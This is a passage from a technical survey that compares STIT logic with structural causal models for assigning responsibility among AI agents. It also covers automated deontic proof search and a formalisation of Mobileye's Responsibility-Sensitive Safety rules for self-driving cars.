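Three agents vote on a motion that needs two yes votes to pass, and all three vote yes. No single agent sees to it that the motion passes, but each pair does, and so do all three together, as with the three sensors that vote on an alarm.

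The modified definition gives a similar answer. If one vote changes, two remain in favour and the motion still passes, even with those two held at their actual values. Changing two votes defeats the motion, so each pair of votes is a cause and a single vote is only part of a cause.

Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, each vote is a cause by itself, because the analyst may change some other variables from their actual values, within limits. If the second agent had voted no, the first agent's vote would have decided the outcome. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. Here k is 1, so each voter has responsibility 1/2. If the result had been two votes to one, k would be 0 for each agent that voted yes, and each would have responsibility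 1.

The degrees do not have to add up to 1, and in the unanimous vote they add up to 3/2. They measure how close each agent came to deciding the outcome, so an operator can't use them directly to divide a fine.

### Two stones and one bottle

In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Both throw accurately, but Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood.

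In a STIT model of the moment when Suzy and Billy throw, the bottle breaks on every history in Suzy's cell for throwing, whether or not Billy throws. The same is true of Billy's cell, so each of them sees to it that the bottle breaks. The deliberative operator gives the same result, because the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown.

For the causal analysis, the model needs variables for the hits as well as the throws:

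- Suzy's stone hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's stone hits if Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either stone hits.

Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, because without it Billy's stone would have broken the bottle. It is still an actual cause, because if we remove her throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit, the bottle survives. No similar choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's stone did hit and would have broken the bottle whatever Billy did. Only Suzy's throw is a cause under the 2005 definition as well.

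This verdict depends on including variables for the hits. In a model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and under the modified definition the cause is the two throws together. A STIT model can include the hits too. Suzy then sees to it that her stone hits, and Billy does not see to it that his does. But Billy still sees to it that the bottle breaks, because [i]φ depends only on what i's choice guarantees, not on how φ comes about. The causal definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, given a mechanism that the modeller has written into the equations.

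Someone hired to protect the bottle has good reason to care that Billy's throw guaranteed that it would break, but whoever decides who should pay for the bottle will probably want to know whose stone hit it.

### Adding causes to STIT

An agent can cause an outcome without guaranteeing it. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) gives an example in which Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have spoiled the shot by hitting Alice's arm, stands petrified. Alice clearly causes Dan's death, but in the simplest STIT model she does not see to it that he dies, because Beth could have prevented it.

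Canavotto's remedy, from joint work with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, gives every action in a STIT model a type, such as "Alice shoots". The modeller also lists which types oppose which others. For example, hitting Alice's arm opposes the shooting. At a given moment, an action is expected to result in φ if φ holds next on every history that passes through that moment and on which the agent performs the action unopposed.

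An agent has potential responsibility for a result φ if φ was to be expected from its action. Its responsibility is strong if the action also passes the but-for test, and plain if the action also passes the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Both are tests for actual causes from legal theory. An action passes the NESS test if it belongs to a combination of actions that the agents actually performed, that guarantees φ, and that contains no smaller combination guaranteeing φ.

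Alice is strongly responsible, because an unopposed shot kills Dan and Dan would have lived without it. Beth's standing still also passes the but-for test, but she is not responsible because nobody expects standing still to kill. A designer whose robot is meant to intervene would need to give it a separate duty to act, since these definitions would usually excuse it for doing nothing.

The definitions give these results for the two test cases:

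- In the vote, every single vote passes the NESS test, because it belongs to a pair that guarantees the result. Whether a single voter is responsible depends on whether the modeller counts a no vote as opposing a yes vote. If so, an unopposed yes vote is one that the other two agents join, and each voter is plainly responsible. If not, only groups are.
- In the throwing case, each throw guarantees the result alone, so Suzy and Billy are both plainly responsible. Nobody is strongly responsible, since either throw would have been enough. All actions take one step in this logic, which leaves it no way to use the order in which the stones arrive.

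Canavotto defends the modeller's freedom to decide which actions oppose each other. People who disagree about a case can then argue about how to describe the events while keeping the same definition of a cause. If the agents come from different companies, though, the companies would have to agree on the list of opposing actions before an accident, because afterwards each would propose the list that clears its own agent.

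Marek Sergot separates two problems for a STIT account of actual causes. The first is to find which members of a set of agents were essential to what the set brought about. The second arises when chance also played a part, and is to find which agents could have ensured a different outcome by acting differently. In the voting example, where two of the three votes suffice, each voter is essential to the two pairs that include it but not to the group of three. In the example of Suzy and Billy, each is sufficient alone, so neither is essential to the pair. No single agent in either example could have ensured a different outcome. Sergot also argues that the logic needs to represent dependences between agents' actions, such as when an assistant brakes because it received a signal.

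*Choice-Driven Counterfactuals* (Canavotto and Pacuit, 2022) addresses that need by adding assumptions about how agents choose by default. Its logic combines STIT with the standard logic of counterfactuals ("if it had been that…"). It has action types, instants for comparing moments on different histories, and a label for deviant actions, which depart from an agent's default behaviour. The paper studies two kinds of models for evaluating what would have happened. Suppose an agent declines a bet on heads, and a coin tossed afterwards lands heads. In rewind models, events run again from the time of the bet, so the coin might land tails if the agent bets. In independence models, events that didn't depend on the bet stay as they were, so the agent would have won by betting.

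Defaults do not settle the two test cases. If the other two agents vote yes by default, the motion passes without the first agent's vote, and if Billy throws by default, the bottle breaks without Suzy's stone. Finding that Suzy's throw was the cause still requires holding fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit.

Streit, in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, accepts that STIT allows some counterfactual reasoning but cannot fully encode the causal reasoning that structural models support. Streit also shows that two rival definitions of responsibility are special cases of probabilistic definitions with different background assumptions. Each has counterexamples, but these do not determine which definition is better. The vote and bottle cases are therefore useful for finding out what a definition measures, but a designer still has to decide what a particular penalty is meant to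 track.

### Turning a causal model into a game

Kerkhove and colleagues connect the two kinds of model directly, by turning a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure. Their construction has six steps:

1. Fix the values of the exogenous variables.
2. Decide which of the other variables belong to agents and which to the environment. Each agent controls one variable.
3. Rank the agents' variables so that each comes after those it depends on. Agents with the same rank move at the same time.
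4. When an agent's turn comes, let it choose any value of its variable, even one that its equation would not produce. At all other times it can only wait.
5. Give every combination of moves its own next state, so that the structure is a tree.
6. Label each state with the values that result from intervening on the causal model with all the moves made so far.

In the car example, the human and the detection system move first, giving four states. The assistant then moves, giving eight final states, for a total of 13 with the starting state. The number of states is always at most about twice the number of combinations of the agents' values, so the construction is practical when it is practical to write out the full table of the model's equations.

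In the causal strategy profile, every agent does what its equation prescribes, given the earlier moves. If all the agents follow this profile, the final state matches the original causal model. If some deviate, the final state matches the model after an intervention on their variables. For instance, if the detection system stays silent and the others follow their equations, the car collides.

Causes therefore correspond to a kind of strategic power. If a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group has a strategy that would have led to a different outcome, provided everyone else follows the causal strategy profile. Kerkhove and colleagues state that the converse is also true, but it holds only if the group has no unnecessary members, a condition their proof leaves out. Without this condition, the human and the detection system together would count as a cause of the safe outcome,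 even though changing the signal alone would produce a crash.

This power is weaker than the ability expressed by ◇[i]φ, which must work whatever the others do. Because STIT formulas can be evaluated on concurrent game structures, the car shows the difference. The signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome, but the detection system does not see to it that there is no collision, since the assistant could still drive on. One stage later, the assistant sees to it by braking. (For such comparisons, the outcome must be read from the final states. Labels on earlier states are forecasts, so "no collision" is already true at the start.)

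In the vote example, each pair of agents has a strategy that defeats the motion while the third agent votes yes, as expected. In the bottle example, Suzy has no strategy that saves the bottle, because Billy's equation makes him throw. She gains one only if the structure is built from a model in which Billy's stone is fixed as not hitting. The translation therefore confirms that Suzy's throw is a cause once the witness is supplied, but it doesn't find the witness. Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

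The translation also requires the causal model to be deterministic and acyclic, with finitely many values for each variable. Two agents that continually adjust to each other would make the model cyclic, unless the modeller used separate variables for each time step. Each structure covers only one setting of the exogenous variables, so an investigator who does not know whether the human was paying attention has to build two structures.

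Other researchers avoid some of these restrictions by replacing structural models. Liu and Belle (2025) argue in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* that structural models cannot be used to reason about time and do not distinguish actions from their effects. They use the situation calculus, a logic of actions and change, in which an outcome follows a recorded sequence of actions. To test whether an opening part of the sequence was a cause, they delete it, along with any later actions that have become impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs. For example, if they delete the action of a robot picking up a block, they also delete the later action of dropping it. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) allows the environment to respond to an action in several ways. An action certainly causes an effect if it is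 a cause in every possible run of the recorded actions, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in at least one.

### Dividing responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, include probabilities from the start. In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. The cars crash unless at least one stops. A car that brakes may still slide, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second.

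For any group of agents A, let v(A) be the probability of the bad outcome if A's members keep to their actual strategies and everyone else acts to make that outcome as unlikely as possible.

| Agents that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| first car | 0.6 |
| second car | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

A car's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total in game theory. To calculate it, we add the agents to the group one at a time, note how much each raises the probability v, and average each agent's contribution over every possible order. The first car raises v by 0.48 if added first and by 0.8 if added second, so its share is 0.64. The second car's share is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its better brakes gave it more power to prevent the crash. The shares add up to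 0.88, and neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, the risk that would have existed even if both had braked.

More generally, if the cars brake with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the first car's responsibility under the definition is (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂) and the second's is (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁). A car that always brakes therefore has no responsibility, even if it slides into the other.

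Mu and Najib also give a yes-or-no definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the strategies of some other agents do not guarantee it, but do once the agent's own strategy is added. The two definitions can give different results. If the first car brakes and the second does not, a crash is never guaranteed, so neither car is responsible under the yes-or-no definition, but the second car's degree of responsibility is 0.08.

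The shares have several of the usual properties of Shapley values: they add up to the avoidable part of the risk, agents with equal influence get equal shares, and agents without influence get nothing. However, an agent's share can fall when the outcome is widened to include more cases, although Mu and Najib claim it never does. In the bottle example, Suzy's share for "Suzy throws" is 1. "The bottle breaks" is a wider outcome, since the bottle breaks whenever she throws, but her share for it is only 1/2 because she divides it with Billy.

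The table compares the verdicts on the two cases.

| Criterion | Three yes votes | Two stones |
|---|---|---|
| sees to it | each pair, and all three together | Suzy, Billy, and the pair |
| could have prevented it whatever the others did | no single agent | no single agent |
| actual cause, modified definition | each pair of votes | Suzy's throw |
| actual cause, 2005 definition | each vote | Suzy's throw |
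| NESS test for single actions | each vote | each throw |
| Shapley value | 1/3 for each voter | 1/2 for each thrower |

The Shapley values are suitable for dividing a fine, but like the NESS test they don't reflect whose stone arrived first. They depend on the agents' strategies and the chances of the outcome, so two cars that both fail to brake have the same shares in every run, whether or not the outcome occurs.

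A model checker can verify claims about these degrees in polynomial memory, but Mu and Najib's algorithm considers every group of agents, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also propose that agents should subtract a multiple of their responsibility from their reward when choosing strategies, and they calculate an equilibrium for the two cars. The figures in that calculation are unreliable. Its formulas give both cars a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the shares of 0.64 and 0.24.

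### Duties derived from goals

A causal model can also be used to work out what an agent should do. In *A logic for instrumental obligation*, Yan and He (2025) analyse statements of the form "in order to achieve this goal, you ought to do that". They follow the philosopher Stephen Finlay, who distinguishes "in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" from "if Max is trying to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd". The first only recommends a means to Max's goal, while the second can sound like an endorsement of what he does.

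Their models add a ranking of facts by importance to a structural causal model. In order to achieve X = x, it ought to be that Y = y under three conditions:

- X = x is not yet true.
- Setting Y to y makes it true.
- No other intervention that makes X = x true leads to a better result.

In one example, John's doctor has told him to lose weight. Either sport or pills would work, but the pills have side effects. Avoiding side effects ranks highest, followed by losing weight. Setting "John does sport" to true achieves the goal without side effects, so John ought to do sport in order to lose weight. Taking pills also achieves the goal but causes side effects, so he has no such duty to take them.

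The logic has complete axioms, and its satisfiability problem is NP-complete, as it is for STIT with one agent. However, the definition does not limit which variables an intervention may change. An intervention can set "John loses weight" to true directly, with an equally good result, so the definition implies that John ought to lose weight in order to lose weight. It also makes it obligatory that he takes the pills and has no side effects, although he cannot prevent the side effects.

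The freedom to intervene on any variable also causes trouble when there are several agents. Suppose two cyclists, Jade on the right and Kai on the left, are heading for a crash, and only avoiding it matters. Moving Jade to the left or moving Kai to the right would avoid the crash if done alone, so by the definition both changes ought to be made. Making both leads to another crash. The operator also does not mention agents, so neither cyclist can tell which duty is theirs. Restricting interventions to the variables that one agent controls, as in the division Kerkhove and colleagues make between agents and environment, would remove these results.

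With that restriction, the instrumental ought would require Jade to keep left as long as Kai's equation puts Kai on the left. The dominance ought does not require this, because it depends on both of Kai's options. An instrumental ought is therefore only as reliable as the equations used to predict the other agents. It also assumes the goal without evaluating it, so an AI agent that treated every such ought as a real duty would help Max as willingly as it would help John.

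### Duties before the event and blame after it

STIT is generally better suited to stating a duty in advance. The designer of one company's robot may have no basis for writing equations that predict how another company's robot will behave, and STIT doesn't require them. Under the dominance ought, or with marked choices, a robot can fulfil its duties by its own choice whatever the others do. After an accident, investigators know what each agent did and can often reconstruct the mechanism from logs. A causal model then lets them use facts that play no part in a guarantee, such as whose stone hit first. *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models* suggests a similar division, with causal models for the causation part of responsibility and STIT for parts that causal models cannot represent effectively.

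The best objection is that a duty and the blame for violating it should concern the same thing. If a rule forbids each agent to see to it that the bottle breaks, Billy violates the rule, yet on the causal account he did not break the bottle. If a rule forbids each agent to see to it that a certain motion passes, all three agents can vote yes without violating the rule, yet each would have responsibility 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. An agent could reasonably complain that it was blamed under a standard it had never been given.

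Some duties are inherently causal, such as the duty not to induce another agent to cheat, and "seeing to it" alone does not capture that duty. Suppose a causal model's equation for the second agent is "cheat if the record shows an accepted cheat". In that model, the first agent's posting of a cheat is a but-for cause of the second agent's copying it. But that equation would not fit every AI model that Vaid tested.

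A designer can meet much of the objection by writing duties about actions, such as "do not throw stones at the bottle". Billy then violates a duty by throwing, and the causal question affects only who pays for the bottle. Criminal law makes a similar distinction between attempted and completed offences. Duties of this kind cover only the dangerous actions that the designer has thought of. A general duty not to cause harm would cover the others, but an agent needs a causal model that predicts how the other agents will respond to apply that duty before acting.

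## Automated proof of what follows from stated duties

A general duty, such as the duty to return what one has borrowed, guides an agent only if the agent can work out which actions it requires or forbids. A program can do this by checking whether the stated duties and facts logically imply a more specific duty. A useful program should answer every such question in finite time and give reasons that others can check.

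In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded Horty's logic of the dominance ought in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. Lyon and van Berkel point out that Athena could verify proofs, but that the encoding included no search procedure guaranteed to stop. If a search had not found a proof, the user could not tell whether the duty did not follow or the program needed more time.

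*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) illustrates the approach with two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The other could delay a patient's expensive painkiller to save money. Of the four ethical codes the paper compares, only one requires the first robot to keep the life support on and the second to give the painkiller on time, and the best outcome can be proved to follow only from that code.

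The proof needs another premise, ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢφ → [i]φ, which Bringsjord and colleagues read as "robots meet their stringent obligations". It is not a theorem of Horty's logic, although they compare it to a theorem of ordinary modal logic. Murakami's axioms make ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢφ equivalent to ⊗ᵢφ, because an agent's duties are the same on every history through the moment. The premise therefore assumes that the robots fulfil all their duties, so the proof shows only that the code leads to a good outcome if the robots obey it.

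### Proving a formula by trying to refute it

Lyon and van Berkel's 2024 paper gives a proof-search procedure that always stops, for any number of agents. It uses models with marked choices and the proof rules from Lyon's 2021 thesis.

To test a formula, the program assumes the formula is false at some world w and works out what else must then be true. It keeps a list of statements labelled with worlds, such as "φ is false at w", and facts about those worlds, such as "w and u are in the same choice cell of agent i". Each rule for extending the list comes from a truth condition or a condition on the models. The table gives the most important rules.

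| If the list contains, or the models require | the program can add |
|---|---|
| [i]φ is false at w | a new world in i's cell at w, where φ is false |
| ⊗ᵢφ is false at w | a new world that is allowed for i, where φ is false |
| ◇φ is false at w | "φ is false at u", for any world u on the list |
| each agent has an allowed world | a new world that is allowed for i |
| allowed choices are whole cells | "v is allowed for i", if v shares a cell of i's with an allowed world |
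| independence of agents | a new world where agent 1 chooses as at w₁, agent 2 as at w₂, and so on |
| agent i has at most k choices (optional) | "these two worlds share a cell of i's", for some pair among any k + 1 worlds |

The last rule splits the search into one case for each pair of worlds, because any pair could share a cell. If agents have at most two choices, any three worlds give three cases. With at most four choices, any five worlds give ten.

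The program closes a case when a statement would have to be both true and false in the same world. If it closes every case, the formula cannot be false anywhere, and the steps in reverse order form a proof. The program never has to guess a lemma, because every formula on its list is part of the formula it is testing. It can apply the rules in any order, because none of them turns a provable line into an unprovable one.

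Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the method with "ought implies can", ⊗ᵢp → ◇[i]p. Suppose the formula is false at a world x.

1. Then ⊗ᵢp is true at x and ◇[i]p is false there.
2. Agent i has at least one allowed world, z.
3. Since ◇[i]p is false, [i]p is false at z.
4. Some world u in i's cell at z therefore makes p false.
5. Since z is allowed for i, so is the rest of its cell, including u.
6. Since ⊗ᵢp is true, p is true at every allowed world, including u. This contradicts step 4.

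The proof also shows that the principle depends on the two conditions on allowed choices but not on the independence of agents. A designer who wants to hold agents strictly liable, even for results they cannot ensure, can block step 5 by deleting the rule about whole cells. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* gives complete sets of rules for all ten versions of the principle.

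Independence matters when the duties of different agents clash. Suppose agent a ought to see to it that a valve is open, and agent b ought to see to it that the same valve is closed. Since "ought" implies "can", each agent must be able to fulfil its duty, but independence rules out both agents being able to. The program therefore rejects the specification, even though each agent's duties are consistent on their own.

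### Making the search stop

Without a further safeguard, the program can run forever on short formulas. Lyon and van Berkel's example is ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, "agent 1 can ensure p or agent 2 can ensure q". This is not valid, because a model with a single world where p and q are both false refutes it. But the program looks for a counter-model by adding new worlds, and it has to make both [1]p and [2]q false at each one:

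- At w, it adds a world u₁ in agent 1's cell, where p is false.
- At u₁, [2]q must also be false, so it adds u₂ in agent 2's cell, where q is false.
- At u₂, [1]p must also be false, so it adds u₃ in agent 1's cell, where p is false.

Without loop checking, the program would continue this way forever. Loop checking records which world each new world was created from. If a new world has the same list of false formulas and the same allowed marks as an ancestor other than the starting world, the program stops extending the chain there. In the example, u₃ matches u₁.

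Every chain must eventually contain a match, because a formula has only finitely many parts. The search is therefore guaranteed to end, but it may take a long time. A formula with 20 parts has more than a million possible sets of parts, and a chain could in principle go through all of them before one recurs.

The independence rule could also create worlds forever, because each new world allows further combinations of choices. The program therefore never applies the rule to worlds that the rule created. Lyon and van Berkel prove that the finished model still contains a world for every combination. A world created by this rule copies agent i's choice from an older world, so the two worlds are in the same cell. If [i]φ must be false at the new world, the program attaches the required example, a world where φ is false, to the older one.

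If no rule can add anything new and a case is still open, the program turns its list into a counter-model. It replaces each world at which it stopped a chain with the matching ancestor. In the example, u₁ replaces u₃ in agent 1's cell at u₂. The user therefore receives either a proof or a finite model in which the formula is false, and can check either one without trusting the program.

Two earlier methods did not cover duties. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gave a search that always stops and produces counter-models, but only for one agent. Negri and Pavlović's *Proof-Theoretic Analysis of the Logics of Agency* (2021) developed a rival system of labelled rules for several agents. Its rules refer to moments and histories, whereas Lyon and van Berkel's refer only to worlds, so their system has fewer rules.

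Researchers disagree about whether Negri and Pavlović's proof search always stops. Negri (2021), in *Alternative Axiomatization for Logics of Agency in a G3 Calculus*, calls their calculus decidable and derives Xu's axioms in it. Lyon and van Berkel reply in a footnote that the search has no loop checking and can run forever on ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q. They work through the example with their own rules, not Negri and Pavlović's, and conjecture that a modified form of their loop checking would fix the search. The dispute concerns only this algorithm, since other methods can decide the logic itself.

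### Three questions about a promise

Lyon and van Berkel apply their method to three tasks and illustrate each with an example about Yara, who has promised to return a friend's hammer before noon. Let a stand for Yara and n for "Yara arrives before noon", so her duty is ⊗ₐn.

The first task, duty checking, asks whether a further duty follows. Yara could walk, and walking would get her there in time: □(f → n), where f means that she goes on foot. Does it follow that she ought to walk? The program tests

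(⊗ₐn ∧ ◇[a]¬n ∧ ◇[a]f ∧ □(f → n)) → ⊗ₐf

and finds a counter-model in which the only allowed choice is one where she arrives in time without walking, perhaps by bus. If the designer adds that walking is the only way to arrive in time, □(n → f), the program finds a proof that she ought to walk.

The counter-model describes one situation that fits the stated duties and facts, and Yara's actual situation may differ from it. Users should therefore not assume that every duty in the counter-model follows from what was stated. In this one, Yara has a duty not to walk because her only allowed choice is to travel by other means, but that duty does not follow from her promise.

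Compliance checking determines whether a planned choice would break a duty. Lyon and van Berkel test whether the duties and facts imply a duty not to make the choice. Checking only that the choice is consistent with the duties isn't enough, since an agent can have a duty and break it. If Yara wants to drive, the program tests whether ⊗ₐ¬car follows. It doesn't, so driving complies with her duties.

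This test depends on the designer stating all the relevant facts. Suppose a closed road will make Yara late if she drives. If the designer leaves this out, driving still passes the test. Adding this fact as □(car → ¬n) reverses the result, because Yara then has a duty not to drive.

Bringsjord and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a robot may perform only actions that it can prove permissible. In Yara's case, the robot could not prove that walking is permissible or that driving is, because the stated duties do not settle which ways of arriving in time are allowed. A robot that cannot prove any available action permissible would stop and wait for people to resolve the question. That precaution is reasonable for a robot that controls life support, but it would be a nuisance in one that runs minor errands, such as returning a hammer.

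The third task, joint fulfilment checking, checks whether an agent can still meet all its duties given the facts. Suppose Yara has also promised to collect a parcel (p) before the post office closes at noon, and she cannot both do this and return the hammer: □([a]p → ¬[a]n). The program proves that the two duties and this fact contradict each other, because at least one of her choices must be allowed, and that choice would have to guarantee both that she returns the hammer and that she collects the parcel, which is impossible.

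A designer should run this check first, because any statement follows from a contradiction. With these two promises recorded, a duty check would confirm that Yara ought to walk, that she ought not to walk, and that she ought to keep the hammer. The proof shows that the promises conflict, but the logic does not rank duties, so it cannot determine which promise she should break.

### Broken duties and later moments

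The logic also lacks conditional duties. Bringsjord and colleagues show why this matters by adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm to a hospital. Jones ought to perform an operation, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones does not operate. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell the patient, while the last two imply that he ought not to. The same derivation works in Lyon and van Berkel's logic, so their program would report that this ordinary situation is impossible.

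Rules of this kind are common in legislation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) gives an example that involves two agents. "Notified bodies" assess whether AI systems conform to the Act's requirements. If a notified body fails in its obligations, the national authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

Let c mean that the body complies and r that the authority restricts it. The obvious formula for the rule is □(¬c → ⊗ₐr), where a is now the authority. If the body is able to break its obligations, this formula gives the authority a duty to restrict the body even where the body complies. This is because ¬c is true at some world of the moment, so the authority has the duty there, and an agent's duties are the same at every world of the moment.

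Writing ⊗ₐ(¬c → r) instead doesn't help. By independence, the authority's choice must allow for a simultaneous violation, so the authority can be sure of fulfilling this duty only by restricting the body whether or not a violation occurs. The designer has to place the response at a later moment than the violation, which requires operators for time. Rong and Ding's logic has such operators and is decidable, but their decision method tries out finite structures rather than searching for a proof. Lyon and van Berkel leave time, knowledge and conditional duties to future work.

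Their language also has operators only for single agents, so it cannot state that the cyclists Jade and Kai ought, as a pair, to avoid a crash. If it had operators for every group of three or more agents, no proof search could stop on every input.

### Running times and proof assistants

With two or more agents, the worst case is NEXPTIME-hard even for single agents' duties, so any correct program will be slow on some inputs. Lyon and van Berkel leave writing and evaluating a prover to future work, and they concede that logical methods may not suit decisions that an agent must make quickly. Bringsjord and colleagues were more optimistic. They expected a robot's ethical code, general knowledge and local facts to total no more than four million formulas, which they thought existing reasoners could handle fast enough. But they gave no timings for Horty's logic, and a large set of simple facts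 can be much easier to process than a short formula with nested operators.

A designer can also use existing provers. Lawniczak and Benzmüller used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Its users can define the operators of another logic and then run general-purpose tools such as Sledgehammer, which looks for proofs, and Nitpick, which looks for models. Both tools worked well on parts of the AI Act expressed in two deontic logics. Neither logic represents agents, but one can express contrary-to-duty obligations.

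The results were worse for a temporal deontic STIT logic. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and the tools refuted none, but Nitpick found no model to confirm that the definitions were consistent. Lawniczak and Benzmüller suspect that the logic has only infinite models, which Nitpick would miss because it looks for finite ones. They conclude that the logic is unsuitable for finding or checking models of the AI Act with existing tools. Lyon and van Berkel's one-moment logic should be easier for such tools, because every invalid formula in it has a finite counter-model.

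Lawniczak and Benzmüller also tried adding agents to the logic that had handled contrary-to-duty obligations. They gave it an operator similar to "sees to it that", whose only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true. This axiom does not guarantee the independence of agents, so a checker that relied on it would not reject clashes like the one over the valve.

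## A case study of safety rules for self-driving cars

Researchers have also tested STIT logic on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars written by engineers at Mobileye, a division of Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) designed the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to match how people understand a driver's duty of care, keep traffic moving, and let engineers prove that a car obeys them.

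### What the rules require

RSS starts from five rules of common sense:

1. A car must not run into the car ahead of it.
2. It must not cut into another lane recklessly.
3. It may accept the right of way from others but may not seize it.
4. It must take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
5. It must prevent any accident that it can prevent without bringing about a different one.

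Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn these into conditions on distance, speed and acceleration. Under the first rule, a car must stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time if that car suddenly brakes. If the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed u, the safe distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it must brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 40 metres. Without any limit on the front car's braking it would be 65 metres, as if that car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers.

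When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over. Similar rules cover sideways movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds this way, no cars collide.

RSS is nearly a closed plan, in the terms used for group duties. No car alone can ensure that nobody crashes, but each controls its own acceleration, and every combination of responses that RSS permits is safe.

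### Writing the rules as duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, extend an analysis they published in 2020. They combine Horty's dominance ought with the temporal logic CTL*. They leave out all distances and speeds so that their conclusions about the software that decides what a car does next hold regardless of the car's physics.

They also leave out rules 4 and 5 as too vague. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page illustrates rule 5 with a car that veers into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle. The RSS paper defines such manoeuvres exactly, but in the physical terms that the logic omits. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a sixth rule, based on the RSS paper's remarks about traffic flow, that a car changing lanes need not wait for a gap so large that no other car has to adjust.

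In the table, [i]ᵈφ is the deliberative operator, G means "now and always", c is a collision with a car ahead, r is a reckless cut-in, pᵢ means that car i proceeds, and gᵢ means that it has the right of way. "Wait" means that car i does not proceed before it receives the right of way.

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first version | ⊗ᵢ¬c | i ought to see to it that it does not hit a car ahead |
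| 1, second version | ⊗ᵢ¬[i]ᵈc | i ought to see to it that it does not deliberatively see to such a collision |
| 2 (simplified) | ⊗ᵢG¬r | i ought to see to it that it never cuts in recklessly |
| 3, for each car | ⊗ᵢG(¬gᵢ → ¬pᵢ) | i ought to see to it that it never proceeds without the right of way |
| 3, for all cars | ⊗(Agt)(g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ) | the cars together ought to see to it that one of them has the right of way |
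| 6 | ¬⊗ᵢ[i]ᵈwait | i, if it wants to change lanes, has no duty to wait deliberatively |

The two versions of rule 1 differ once a crash is inevitable. The first duty lapses, since "ought" implies "can". The second remains but is trivially fulfilled, because nobody deliberatively sees to what is already settled. The second version is also much weaker than the RSS rule. A car that follows one metre behind another does not see to a collision, because the front car may never brake. The rear car therefore fulfils this duty while violating the safe distance.

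Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argued in 2020 that temporal logic alone was not enough to specify a self-driving car's obligations. They pointed to the difference between what a car will do and what it ought to do, and gave an example about overtaking. A car is stuck behind a slower one and can stay there or pull out into the oncoming lane. Staying avoids the risk of a head-on collision, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the histories on which it soon returns are better than those on which it doesn't, so it now ought to return within two time steps. Both duties follow from one assignment of values, whereas in temporal logic a designer would have to write a separate rule for what to do after each mistake.

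Engineers do not need a logic of duty for other purposes, however. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite an encoding of RSS in temporal logic that is used to monitor recorded drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion to prove that RSS prevents collisions between cars driving one behind the other. This proof includes the braking distances that the deontic version omits, so it tests more of what RSS requires. The deontic version adds a statement of who must do what and what follows if they do not.

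### A duty to make others give way

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive two consequences they consider unacceptable. The first comes from their original formula for rule 3, ⊗ᵢ(¬pᵢ ∨ eᵢ), where eᵢ means that every other car gives way to i.

1. Suppose car i skids on a wet road, so that it is settled that i proceeds.
2. Then ¬pᵢ is false on every history through that moment.
3. Every undominated choice guarantees ¬pᵢ ∨ eᵢ, so every undominated choice guarantees eᵢ.
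4. Therefore i ought to see to it that every other car gives way.

They reject this because car i does not control the other cars, and they replace the formula with the one in the table. But ¬gᵢ → ¬pᵢ is equivalent to ¬pᵢ ∨ gᵢ, so the same steps give the skidding car a duty to see to it that it has the right of way. The new formula therefore has much the same problem as the old one.

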